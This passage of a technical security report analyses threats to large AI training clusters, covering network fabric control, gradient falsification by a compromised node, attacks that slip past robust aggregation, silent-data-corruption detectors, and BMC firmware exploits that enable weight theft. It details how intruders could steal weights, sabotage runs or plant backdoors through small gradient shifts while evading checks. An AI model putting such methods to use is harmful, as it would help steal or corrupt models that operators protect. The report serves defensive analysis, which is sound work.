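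*Bedrock* needs programmable switches, and its memory rules alone can take up 69 percent of the scarce lookup memory in the switch tested. On a programmable network card, the same defenses cut throughput by as much as 53 percent. The prototype also turns off RDMA's checksum, because the switch cannot recalculate it after changing the connection number. Xing and colleagues consider that checksum redundant on Ethernet, but Ethernet's checksum protects each cable separately, so data damaged inside a switch could arrive with a valid Ethernet checksum. Training operators already worry about silent data corruption and may not want to give up RDMA's end-to-end check.

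*Bedrock* is an identity check, so it does not stop a captured rank that acts under its own identity. It also assumes that the switches are trustworthy. An intruder with administrator rights on a node could presumably disable the kernel program there, but could not pose as another node without controlling a switch.

### Who controls the fabric

On InfiniBand, one program, the subnet manager, has most of the control over the switches. It discovers the devices on the network by sending them management packets. It then gives each card and switch a local address and computes the forwarding tables that switches use to route packets. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) adds that the subnet manager monitors the network for failures.

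The subnet manager also divides the network into partitions. Every packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and a card accepts the packet only if the key matches an entry in its table. One bit of the key marks a machine as a full or a limited member. Limited members can talk to full members but not to one another, so a storage server can be a full member and its clients limited members if the clients should stay apart. Switches can also check partition keys at their ports, which is safer because an intruder who controls a node may also control its card.

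A partition can stop other machines on the fabric from communicating with the example job's nodes. It does not separate the job's 2,048 nodes from one another if they are all full members of the same partition. The partition key is also not a cryptographic secret, since it travels unencrypted like the rkey.

An attacker who controls the subnet manager can add a machine to a partition, cut nodes off, or reroute traffic through a switch he has captured. He could also give a victim's address to another machine. He can affect the entire fabric, even if he has never logged in to a compute node.

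Taranov and colleagues found that an intruder can do some of this without capturing the subnet manager. An administrator on a node could change the address of that node's own card, although engineers generally believed that only the subnet manager could assign addresses. The subnet manager detected the change and restored the correct address, but this sometimes took several seconds, which was long enough to inject packets as another machine. InfiniBand provides a management key that devices can require before accepting changes, so operators should check that they have set one.

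### Ethernet and NVLink

RDMA over Converged Ethernet, or RoCE, carries nearly the same RDMA packet as InfiniBand inside an ordinary internet packet, but it has no subnet manager. Operators configure the switches with their usual tools and can separate groups of machines with virtual networks and address filters. Ethernet's familiarity also helps attackers, because anyone with administrator access to a node can change its IP address with a standard command. Ordinary filters can block a false address if the operator sets them up for each port, but they do not check rkeys or memory addresses.

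Links such as NVLink work more like an extension of memory than a network. Driver software maps part of one accelerator's memory into the address space of another. The second accelerator can then read and write that memory with ordinary memory instructions, without a connection number or an rkey. Protection depends largely on the software that sets up the mapping.

In the example job, NVLink connects accelerators only within a node, and an intruder with full control of a node would already control all eight of its accelerators. In racks where NVLink joins 72 accelerators, it connects different nodes. Such a rack could hold 72 of the 512 slices in a copy of the model, or 14 percent of the weights, compared with 1.6 percent on one node of the example. An intruder on one node could reach slices on other nodes only if the mapping software allowed it, so protecting the weights depends partly on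 that software.

### Switches that add gradients

Some switches take part in the all-reduce, a feature NVIDIA sells as SHARP. The switches form a tree with the ranks at the bottom. Each rank sends its gradient to the nearest switch, which adds up the gradients it receives and passes the sum upward. The top switch completes the sum and sends it back down to all the ranks.

When the switches add the gradients, each rank sends much less data. Without such switches, a common form of all-reduce arranges the ranks in a ring and passes partial sums around it. Each of *N* ranks sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of its gradient. In the example job, 32 ranks hold the same slice in different copies of the model, and each slice has a gradient of 3.9 GB at two bytes per weight. Each rank would send about 7.6 GB in a full all-reduce around the ring, but 3.9 GB if the switches do the adding.

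Ordinary encryption between ranks cannot work with this arrangement, because a switch must read values to add them. Authentication between ranks also fails, because the switch produces a sum that no rank sent. An operator could encrypt and authenticate each cable separately, but the switch would have to hold the keys. The job's trust domain therefore includes the switches, the software that builds the tree, and anyone who can replace the switches' firmware.

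A compromised switch at the top of the tree could read the combined gradient or change it. If it changed the gradient, all 32 copies would receive the same wrong result, so comparing them would not reveal the change. The operator could repeat a step with the feature turned off and compare the results. But even an uncompromised switch might give a slightly different answer, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. An attacker could try to hide a small change within that difference.

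### Slowing a job through flow control

RDMA cards handle lost packets poorly, so operators try to prevent any loss. On Ethernet, a switch with a full queue sends a pause signal to the device before it. In congestion control, a separate mechanism, switches mark packets that pass through a long queue, and the receiver then signals the sender to slow down.

*LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker could exploit the combination of pauses and congestion control. Several machines send short bursts of traffic to the same switch port. The resulting pauses spread to other switches, whose queues also fill. Congestion control then slows connections that share no link with the bursts. These connections lose speed within microseconds but recover much more slowly, so the attacker can stay idle most of the time.

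In simulations, attackers with about 2 percent of the machines slowed nearly every connection, with average losses between 8 and 53 percent depending on the workload. On a real cloud cluster, the attack reduced performance in NCCL's communication tests by 18 to 56 percent. The effect on a training run would probably be smaller, because accelerators spend part of each step computing. Two percent of the example's nodes is 41, so the attack suits a co-tenant with many rented machines better than an intruder on a single node. The experiments used Ethernet, so the figures do not apply directly to InfiniBand, which prevents packet loss by letting a device send only when the next one has announced free space.

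An attacker with administrator rights on a single machine can forge the messages that tell a sender to slow down, because those messages carry no proof of origin. Taranov and colleagues did this and cut a connection from 2,713 megabytes a second to 0.04. At that speed, sending one accelerator's 3.9 GB gradient would take 27 hours instead of 1.4 seconds, and other ranks would have to wait for it. IPsec would reject the forged messages, but it would not stop another attack they found, in which an ordinary user forges a request to disconnect. The network card keeps the connection open, but applications accept the request and close it.

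Jobs that share a network card can also slow one another down. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) tested NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card and found that a malicious container could exhaust its caches and processing units and so slow the other containers. Linux can limit how many RDMA connections each group of processes opens, though Taranov and colleagues found that few administrators knew about the feature. This limit helps against a flood of connections, but less against resource-intensive requests sent over a few permitted connections. Giving each node to one job at a time keeps other tenants off the node's card.

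### When the run spans several sites

When a training run spans several sites, part of its private network lies in cables outside the operator's buildings, and perhaps on another company's equipment.

Suppose the example job runs 16 copies of the model at each of two sites. Each site combines its own gradients and then exchanges the results with the other. Because the job shards its optimizer state across all 32 copies, each site updates half of the weights and sends them to the other site after every step. Someone who could read both directions of an unencrypted link would therefore obtain the whole 2 TB model in a single step, without breaking into any computer. Reading one direction would give them half.

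Encryption is much easier to justify here than between all the ranks. In each step, about 1 TB of gradients and 1 TB of weights cross the link in each direction. If a step took ten seconds, this traffic would fill four 400-gigabit links, so the operator would need encryption equipment for only a few cables. Fast encryption hardware might add a few microseconds of delay, which would hardly matter because light already takes about half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometers of fiber.

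Encrypting the cables makes traffic between the sites private again, but both sites still belong to one trust domain, and each now depends on the other's administrators, switches and physical security. An intruder at the weaker site can send packets through the encrypted link just as a legitimate rank would, and the network cards at the other end will check only the same few numbers as in any other packet.

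## What one compromised node can do to a training run

An intruder who controls a node also controls its ranks, and the other ranks keep accepting messages from them. The intruder can copy weights, alter them or stop the run. How much the intruder can do depends largely on how the developer divided the work among nodes.

### How much of the model passes through a node

A node in the example job holds about 31 GB of the 2 TB of weights, or one sixty-fourth of the model. An intruder on that node could record every new version of its share but would never see the rest, however long he waited. Pipeline parallelism passes activations, the intermediate results that layers compute, from node to node, while the weights stay in place. A rank exchanges weights only with the 31 ranks that hold the same slice in the other copies of the model.

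Under full sharding alone, each of the 16,384 accelerators would store only 122 megabytes of weights, but all 2 TB would pass through it in every step. The program overwrites each layer soon after using it, but the intruder can save different layers in different steps. If the model has 100 layers of 20 GB each and a step takes ten seconds, he can save the whole model in about 17 minutes by saving one layer per step. The layers would come from slightly different versions of the model, but late in training the weights change so little over a hundred steps that the combined copy would probably work almost as well as one saved from a single step.

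Some developers use full sharding between nodes and tensor parallelism inside them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a tensor-parallel group usually consists of the accelerators in one node. In a node with eight accelerators, each receives an eighth of every layer, but an intruder who controls the whole node has all eight parts.

| Layout on 16,384 accelerators | Weights one node stores | Weights one node sees in a step |
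|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism in the node, pipeline of 64 nodes (the example) | 31 GB | 31 GB |
| Full sharding alone | about 1 GB | 2 TB |
| Full sharding between nodes, tensor parallelism inside | about 1 GB | 2 TB |

Developers choose a pipeline for speed and memory, but it also makes the weights harder to steal. A thief who knows the layout must compromise 64 nodes, one for each stage, and each can come from any of the 32 copies. If he chose nodes at random, he would need about 280 on average. This protection is limited because the nodes run identical software and probably share the flaw that let him in.

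Every node has the complete training program, so a thief who controls one node can copy all of the code. Accelerator memory also contains training data and gradients, as Guo and Tomlinson point out. If the node can read the checkpoints in storage, the thief can copy the whole model, however the job is split across nodes. The thief still has to get the copy out of the cluster, which takes time and may attract attention.

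### One false gradient can set the average

Under data parallelism, the optimizer uses the average of the workers' gradients. Suppose four workers each compute the gradient for a single weight. Three send their true gradients of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 3.0. An attacker who controls the fourth can make the average any number *t* by sending 4*t* − 3.0, because (3.0 + 4*t* − 3.0)/4 = *t*. To make the average −1, the attacker sends −7, and the optimizer moves the weight in the wrong direction.

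Adding honest workers does not prevent this. With *N* workers, the dishonest one multiplies its target average by *N* and subtracts the sum of the others' gradients. It can also shift the average by a chosen amount without that sum, by adding *N* times the amount to its honest gradient. In the example job, with 32 copies of the model, it would add 0.32 to shift the average by 0.01.

Computer scientists use the term Byzantine, from a thought experiment about disloyal generals, for a participant that may send arbitrary values. A Byzantine worker is harder to handle than a crashed one because its messages arrive on time and in the right format.

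### Partial sums in the ring

In a ring all-reduce, a rank also handles its neighbors' contributions. If four ranks, A to D, pass data around a ring, each cuts its gradient into four chunks, and all four chunks travel at once.

The chunk that starts at A contains A's value of 1.0 for one weight. A sends it to B, which adds 1.2 and sends 2.2 to C. C adds its value and sends the result to D, which adds 0.8 and now has the total. The other chunks start at B, C and D and finish at A, B and C. After three rounds, each rank has the complete sum of one chunk. In three more rounds, the ranks pass the finished chunks around until each rank has all four. Each rank has then sent six quarter-size chunks, or 1.5 times the size of its gradient, which agrees with the formula 2(*N* − 1)/*N*.

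If an intruder controls C, it receives 2.2 and can send D any number. D receives only one number and cannot recover what A and B put into it, so C can erase their contributions as well as falsify its own. C also completes the chunk that started at D, where it receives the exact total of the honest values. It can replace that total, and the other three ranks will all use the replacement.

C could also alter finished chunks that it forwards. Ranks after C in the ring would then get a different result from those before it, and the copies of the model would drift apart. This is easier to detect because all copies should be identical. A saboteur would do better to change the sums before they are complete, so that every copy receives the same wrong result.

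In the example job, the intruder can change the weights more directly. The job shards its optimizer state across the 32 copies, so the rank that completes a chunk also applies the optimizer to it and sends the others the updated weights. Each rank alone updates its 61 million weights, and each node alone updates its 488 million. An intruder on a node can ignore the gradients and write whatever numbers he wants for those weights, and all 32 copies will load them. He doesn't need to touch a checkpoint, because the job will save his weights in the next one.

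### What clipping limits

Most training programs limit the effect of an unusually large gradient by clipping it. They compute the gradient's norm, which is its length as a vector with one component per weight. If the norm exceeds a set limit, they scale the whole gradient down to that length without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, for example, a gradient of (−30, 40), whose norm is 50, becomes (−0.6, 0.8).

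Training programs usually clip the average gradient rather than each worker's contribution, which can help a saboteur. Suppose the honest workers contribute a gradient of length 0.5 to the average, and the saboteur contributes one of length 50 in another direction. Clipping the average to length 1 shrinks the honest part to about 0.01, so the optimizer takes a step of ordinary size almost exactly in the saboteur's direction. The norm before clipping would reveal the attack if the operator records it, so a careful saboteur would keep the norm below the limit, where clipping has no effect.

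Clipping does not reliably contain even random errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two language models of about one billion parameters or fewer on six GPUs, with a clipping limit of 1.0. They flipped random bits in the results of computations 813 times. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers each time, both runs ended in infinite or undefined values. With a check that reacted only to such values, the runs finished, but their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 29 and 37 points higher than without faults.

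### Krum and robust aggregation

Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proved that no weighted sum of the gradients can withstand even one Byzantine worker. They proposed a rule called Krum, which picks a single gradient that has many others close to it.

Krum assumes that at most *f* of the *n* workers are Byzantine. For each gradient, it adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other gradients. The optimizer then uses only the gradient with the lowest total. The rule requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so tolerating one Byzantine worker takes at least five workers in total.

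Suppose four honest workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, and a saboteur sends −7. Krum scores each gradient by adding its two smallest squared distances to the others. The score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for 1.1, 0.05 for both 1.0 and 1.2, 0.13 for 0.8, and about 125 for −7. Krum chooses 1.1, the gradient with the lowest score, so the saboteur has no effect on this step. However, the optimizer loses the benefit of averaging because it follows a single worker's noisy gradient.

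With 32 copies of the model, Krum would tolerate up to 14 bad ones. But the proof also assumes that honest gradients don't scatter too widely compared with the length of the true gradient. This assumption may well fail in a large model, especially late in training when the true gradient is small.

Later attacks exploit this scatter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault observed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that small differences in many weights add up to a large distance. An attacker can therefore match the honest average almost everywhere and put a large error into a single weight without standing out. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of weights. In one accelerator's slice of the example model, which has nearly two billion weights, the error could be about 44,000 times the normal spread of that weight's gradient.

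An attacker can also do damage while keeping the gradient for every weight within the normal spread, as *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed. The paper's attackers estimated the average and spread of the gradients from the workers they controlled, then shifted those workers' gradients slightly in the same direction. With 20 percent of the workers, they cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50 percent despite the defenses of the time. They could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input, without reducing the model's normal accuracy.

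An intruder on one node influences only one copy in 32, or 3 percent, so that result does not transfer directly. However, he can repeat a small shift over many steps. If he shifts his gradient by one standard deviation, the average shifts by 1/32 of a standard deviation, while chance alone moves it nearly six times as much in a typical step. But his shift always points the same way, so it accumulates faster than the random movements, which partly cancel out. After 32 steps, the accumulated shift is as large as the accumulated noise, and after 3,200 steps, it is ten times as large.

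Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, had workers submit a running average of their past gradients. Averaging cancels much of the noise, which makes a persistent shift easier to see. This seems a better defense against a patient attacker than judging each step on its own. But most of the evidence on such defenses comes from small image classifiers, which are a weak guide to a model with a trillion parameters.

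### What robust rules cost

With 1,024 copies of a model, each rank in a ring all-reduce sends about twice the size of its gradient. If each rank compared all the gradients itself, it would have to collect 1,023 of them, about 512 times as much traffic. In the example job, each rank would receive 121 GB per step instead of 7.6 GB, which would take 2.4 seconds instead of 0.15 over a 50 GB/s link.

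Each rank can reduce this traffic by collecting only one chunk of the gradient from every copy and applying the rule to that chunk. This works for Krum too, because the squared distances over separate chunks add up to the full squared distance, so the ranks only need to exchange partial sums. The traffic is close to that of an ordinary all-reduce. But the other ranks have to accept each chunk's result from the rank that computed it, and a compromised rank can falsify that result. Blanchard and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a trustworthy central server. Without one, a rank can avoid relying on the others' results only by receiving all 1,023 gradients in full.

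### Work that no other rank repeats

Robust aggregation compares several estimates of the same gradient, which data parallelism provides because each copy of the model computes one. The ranks within a copy do different work, so their outputs can't be compared this way. Two ranks in a tensor-parallel group compute different parts of a matrix product, so a difference between their results doesn't indicate an error, and choosing one result over the other would make the product wrong. In a pipeline, the fourth stage receives only one version of the third stage's activations, so it has nothing to compare them with.

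False activations from one node change what later stages compute in the forward pass, and the resulting false gradients affect the earlier stages in the backward pass. One node can therefore distort its copy's gradients for all 64 stages. A rule that compares the 32 copies might reject these gradients, but it would also discard the work of the copy's 63 honest nodes, and it cannot identify the compromised one. An attacker could exceed Krum's limit by compromising one node in each of 15 copies, which is only 0.7 percent of the cluster's nodes.

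An operator could check each stage by having another node repeat it. Gensyn's *CheckFree* describes an earlier system, Bamboo, in which each node also runs its neighbor's part of the model so that training can continue after a crash. The duplicate results could in principle also be used for this check, but each node needs twice the memory, which Gensyn considers impractical for large models.

Krum would not protect the 488 million weights that a node updates for everyone else, because the node sends them out after Krum has combined the gradients. The operator needs a separate check on the optimizer's output, whatever method is used to combine gradients.

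### What faulty chips do unnoticed

Much of the recent evidence about how incorrect values affect large language model training comes from silent data corruption. These hardware faults show how far one machine's errors can spread before anyone notices.

The early figures on silent data corruption came from developers' reports on their own models. Meta reported six suspected cases during the Llama 3 run, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. According to Ma and colleagues, Google kept spare machines ready and used them to scan for these errors.

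Developers miss most cases unless they use special tools. Lei, Zheng and colleagues ran a detector in ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. The example job would use about as many accelerator-hours in 90 days, so at ByteDance's rate it would have about 18 incidents, 15 of them silent.

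The faults were also hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and it went wrong once. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication, where the error rate was about two in a billion.

Ma and colleagues measured how such machines affect a model. A cloud provider gave them 15 nodes that had failed its tests, and they trained identical models on each faulty node and on a healthy one. They set up the computation so that healthy machines always produced identical results, and any difference therefore came from the fault. To measure each step's error separately, they copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty node after every step. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1 percent of the gradient's length.

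Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate. During pretraining, the loss on every faulty node stayed nearly identical to the healthy node's, while its weights steadily drifted away from the healthy node's weights. On one node, nothing happened for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly. How fast a model drifted depended little on how often its node made errors. They think that even a small error can push training onto a different path, after which ordinary training steps carry the weights further away.

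Most models fine-tuned on faulty nodes were about as accurate as those from the healthy node, and their answers differed from the healthy node's by no more than reordering the training data would cause. In one run, however, the loss jumped shortly before the end, and the finished model got none of the test questions right, compared with 91 percent for the healthy node's model. The loss jumped similarly on two other nodes, but earlier in training, and those runs recovered.

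Other studies also found both harmless and ruinous faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that permanent GPU faults often left the loss looking normal even though training settled on different weights, and that some faults made training diverge. An Amazon study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is, so an operator cannot judge a fault by its size alone.

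The size of a jump in the loss is also a poor guide to how much lasting damage a fault does. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of a model and measured both the largest jump in loss and the damage that remained at the end. The most lasting damage came from faults in the queries and keys, the values a model uses to decide how much attention to give each earlier token, though these faults hardly changed the loss at first. Faults in several other parts caused large jumps that later training mostly repaired. An alarm on sudden jumps would therefore tend to catch the errors that do the least lasting damage. Over 813 injections, corrupting just ten numbers at a time raised the final perplexity of the two test models by 4.0 and 5.4.

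### Random faults and chosen errors

A random fault usually leads to a different model that is about as good. A saboteur who wants a worse model, or one with a particular flaw, can push the training in the same direction at every step. He can also keep each error small, avoid the kind of jump that ruined the fine-tuning run, and have the node compute correctly while the operator tests it.

The fault studies therefore understate the harm an attacker could do with errors of the same size, but they also overstate the influence of a single node. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the entire model trained on the faulty machine, whereas in the example job a node contributes to only one of 32 copies. An attacker could compensate by sending errors 32 times as large, but these would be easier to notice. None of the fault studies tested whether an attacker could plant a chosen behavior in a large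 model from one node, and random errors cannot show how hard that would be.

A hardware fault and an attack can look alike to an operator. In one of ByteDance's incidents, error correction missed a single flipped bit in accelerator memory. An attacker might flip such a bit on purpose, and an engineer who found it would probably just replace the GPU.

### Recomputation, replay and comparison

The obvious way to detect a wrong result is to compute it again. Doing everything twice would normally double the work, but *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, reduced the extra time to between 3 and 14 percent on up to 32 GPUs. It used time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle, and it took advantage of the fact that many training programs already compute activations twice, because they discard them to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass.

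Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys, whose errors are hard to detect later. For the rest of the forward pass, they compare how strongly each layer amplifies its input on different ranks. If one rank differs too much from the others, the program repeats the whole step. The method slowed training of their two models by 1.7 and 6.8 percent and kept both close to a fault-free run. But in separate tests, the comparison between ranks caught only 17 of 48 small faults in one model and 7 of 48 in the other.

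*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) instead describes a detector that looks for suspicious changes to the weights and repeats the latest step when it finds one. The paper calls the detector lightweight, but a version of it slowed training by 11 to 12 percent when Xia and colleagues tested it.

ByteDance's detector compares short fingerprints of activations in the forward pass with fingerprints of the same activations recomputed in the backward pass. It also uses a checksum to check matrix multiplication. If *C* is the product of matrices *A* and *B*, adding up each row of *C* should give the same numbers as adding up each row of *B* and multiplying *A* by the result. The second method takes much less computation than recomputing *C*. If the two results differ, the detector repeats part of the multiplication while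 the GPU is idle.

Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable, and Lei and colleagues explain why this can happen. Training programs round results to 16 bits, and the rounding errors can hide a real fault. GPUs add up products at 32 bits before they round, so Lei and colleagues computed the checksum from those more precise values. In their tests, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for checksums from rounded results to detect them about as reliably. In production, the detector slowed jobs by only 0.86 percent, partly because it checked just a sample of the multiplications.

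*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another team at ByteDance, describes a method for finding the faulty GPU after something has gone wrong. The team divides the cluster into two halves that process identical data and compares fingerprints of their results at the boundaries between pipeline stages. This adds 3 percent overhead while it runs and shows which stage is faulty. The team then replays the step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result until it finds the first difference. The method has resolved 40 incidents. Standard stress tests had missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs, partly because many fail only on particular data.

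| Method | Where the second result comes from | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every operation (Park and colleagues) | The same accelerators | 3 to 14 percent |
| Repeat queries and keys, monitor the rest (Xia and colleagues) | The same accelerator; other ranks for the monitoring | 1.7 to 6.8 percent |
| Checksums and fingerprints (Lei and colleagues) | The same accelerator | 0.86 percent with sampling, up to 2.6 percent in tests without it |
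| Two halves on identical data (Zheng and colleagues) | Another copy of the model | 3 percent while the search runs |

These methods differ most in how well they would resist an intruder. When a node checks its own results, an intruder can alter the comparison program so that it always reports a match. This is harder when a different machine computes the second result and a third compares the two.

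Ma and colleagues suggest a check of this kind that could run throughout training. The operator adds one extra copy of the model, which repeats the work of a different regular copy at each step. If the two gradients differ, something is wrong. In the example job, the extra copy needs 512 accelerators, or about 3 percent more hardware. Because it repeats a whole copy's work, it also covers tensor and pipeline parallelism, which Krum does not.

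The extra copy can check only one of the 32 copies at each step. If it chooses at random, an attacker who falsifies the gradient at every step has an even chance of being caught within 22 steps and a 96 percent chance within 100, but one who falsifies only a single step has a 97 percent chance of escaping. For the check to work, the node must not learn that it is being tested before it sends its gradient, and the comparison must use the gradient that actually went into the sum.

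Recomputing samples of a node's gradients on a second node doesn't check the partial sums that the first node forwards or the weights that it updates for other nodes. The operator would have to recompute samples of those as well. If the same malicious package runs in every rank, both nodes will produce the same false gradient.

Any such comparison requires identical computations to give bit-for-bit identical results. Ordinary training often doesn't meet this requirement, because the order of additions can vary between runs. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order and the random numbers and found that the step time changed by no more than 0.01 percent. If other clusters can match this, there is little reason to give up exact comparison for speed.

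Finding an error by replaying the training run afterwards takes much more computing power when errors are rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault that appears in one step in 10,000 takes about 2.9 times the computing power of the entire training run with ordinary software replay. An attacker can deliberately choose an error rate as low as the one a defective chip has by accident. Continuously checking random samples would catch such rare errors only occasionally, so the operator may have to record enough of each step to investigate it later.

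### Stopping the run

Interrupting a job requires much less skill than altering its result. If one rank stops responding, the job crashes when a time limit expires. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a failed network link can have the same effect. Links were the most common cause of failure in a cluster the team studied for ten months. Their software switches to a backup link and saves nearly 90 percent of the GPU time that such failures would otherwise waste, but it would not help against a rank that has been made to send nothing.

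A job can recover from a single crash, but repeated crashes can stop its progress. *SPARe* (2026), a study of training on more than 100,000 GPUs, tested a case in which restarts take up most of the time. A job that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in the time that jobs with redundant workers would have needed to finish. An intruder could try to create the same conditions on a smaller cluster, but each crash gives the operator another chance to find and remove the node. The intruder could do more damage by slowing the node slightly, because there would be no crash to investigate.

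## Compromise of firmware and hardware below the operating system

Reinstalling a node's operating system removes an intruder only if the intruder has not changed the software that runs below it. A server contains many small computers with their own firmware, and some of them can control everything that starts after them. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to this firmware among the most significant for AI data centers, because it runs with high privileges and can remain even after the disks are replaced.

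### The programmable devices in a node

The BMC is a computer with its own processor, memory, storage and operating system. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, points out that it starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down, until someone cuts the power. A single BMC login lets an administrator see the server's screen, use its keyboard, turn it on or off, update its firmware and choose what it boots from.

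The boot firmware, which on modern servers follows a standard called UEFI, prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. Whoever controls it can alter the operating system on the way in. The other devices have narrower jobs, but several of them handle the weights. Details vary between manufacturers, but a typical node looks like this:

| Device | What it can read or change | Who can update it | Survives reinstallation? |
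|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Power, console, boot settings, other firmware; on some models the host's memory | BMC administrators; often also the host's administrator | Yes |
| Boot firmware | The operating system and everything else that starts later | The host's administrator; the BMC | Yes |
| Network card | Traffic to and from the node; the memory it may access | The host's administrator | Yes |
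| Accelerator | Weights, activations and gradients in its memory; results | The host's administrator, with firmware the maker has signed; on some servers the BMC | Partly |
| Storage controller | Data on the node's own disks | The host's administrator | Yes |
| Power and rack controllers | Electricity and cooling, rarely data | Cluster or building administrators | Yes |

Malicious firmware on a network card could skip the RDMA checks on keys and addresses. It could also copy model weights without running any program on the host, since in the example job a node's 31 GB of weights pass through its network cards after every step.

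An accelerator has several control processors besides the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines those in NVIDIA's H100. A small security processor starts first. The driver on the host then sends it the firmware for a second processor, which manages the GPU, and the security processor checks NVIDIA's signature before starting that firmware. Reinstalling the host therefore replaces the second processor's firmware, but the rest of the firmware remains in a chip on the board. NVIDIA does not publish the firmware, so Gu and colleagues inferred what each processor does from patents and from its exchanges with the driver. They assume that an attacker who controls the host may reflash the GPU or reach its settings through the BMC, but this assumption does not show that a malicious image would pass the signature check.

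A management bus inside the server connects many of these devices to the BMC. According to Moore, a device only has to be plugged in to use the bus and needs no credential. The BMC requests a description from each device, and Moore found BMC software that doesn't check the lengths given in the replies, which can let a device overwrite the BMC's memory. A malicious network card could in principle take over the BMC this way. Even if each node had only one BMC, one boot chip, eight accelerators and eight network cards, the example job would depend on 36,864 devices with firmware.

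### From the management network to the host

To reach the BMC, an attacker might enter the management network through an administrator's computer. That network can be less isolated than planned, because some boards let the BMC share the server's ordinary network port. An attacker might also reach the BMC from inside the server if it runs OpenBMC, open-source software that several large manufacturers have adopted. On these systems, someone with administrator access to the host can create a BMC account without a BMC password, because the channel between host and BMC requires no authentication. Moore reports that companies renting out whole servers disable this channel.

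An attacker who can connect to a BMC can try to log in. Many BMCs still support IPMI, a management protocol with a weakness that has been public since 2013. Before login, the BMC sends a code computed from an account's password to anyone who gives that account's name. The attacker can then test guesses against the code on his own computer, where no lockout stops him. Manufacturers cannot remove this reply without violating the IPMI standard.

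In Moore's sample of 130,448 management devices on companies' internal networks, 47 percent sent such a code. HPE gave some servers eight-digit factory passwords, and one GPU can try all 100 million combinations in seconds. Moore found 694 servers at 84 organizations that still used the factory password.

An attacker who controls the BMC can control how the server starts. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team tested BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. The team, which presented its work in 2023, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, one of which ran the attacker's code on the BMC without a login. That exploit was easier to write because the firmware lacked standard defenses against memory errors. From the BMC, the team could write to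 the flash chip that holds the server's boot settings, and it confirmed that this was enough to turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that a server loads when it starts.

In the last step, NVIDIA's team used the BMC's remote keyboard to change the host's start-up options and got a command line on the host without any user's password. Secure Boot was already off on that machine. An intruder who did this to a node of the example job would control its eight ranks, and reinstalling the node would not remove the intruder from the BMC. The attack requires a restart, which would interrupt the job, but the job already stops every three hours, so another interruption would be less likely to draw attention.

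Some BMCs can read the host's memory without a restart. HPE's older iLO 4 can do this through a 16-megabyte window, and in 2019 researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. On some other servers, the operator can block such access with the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device may reach. The iLO 4 window covers only the host's memory, and a model's weights are mostly in the accelerators' own memory.

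Moore found that BMC firmware from six vendors lists the commands for an AMD processor's power limit under "User", the privilege level for ordinary accounts. He read this in the firmware, and a given device may enforce stricter rules. If it doesn't, anyone with such an account could throttle one node's main processor and slow the whole job.

### One flaw on 2,048 nodes

Another flaw in AMI's software, CVE-2024-54085, became public in March 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had the maximum severity score, 10.0. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, explains in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* that the BMC skipped the login for requests from the server's own internal interface. The BMC identified those requests by a field that the sender could fill in, so an attacker could remotely gain administrator access.

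Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on two server models, including the HPE Cray XD670, which is built for eight GPUs. AMI had fixed a similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium could not yet tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix. It knew of no attacks at the time. On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives July 16 as the deadline for a fix. The entry has no details of the attacks, so it does not show whether they involved an AI cluster.

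CISA had warned about management interfaces two years earlier, in a directive to federal agencies. Eclypsium wrote at the time that data center attackers often directly targeted these interfaces and their passwords.

Such a flaw is much worse in a training cluster because the nodes are so alike. The 2,048 nodes of the example job would probably have the same BMC and firmware and share one management network. An intruder who has taken over one BMC can repeat the attack on the others. At one minute per node, taking over the 64 nodes that hold a complete copy of the model would take about an hour, if the intruder knew which nodes to choose. Taking over all 2,048 would take about 34 hours, or less if the intruder attacked several at once.

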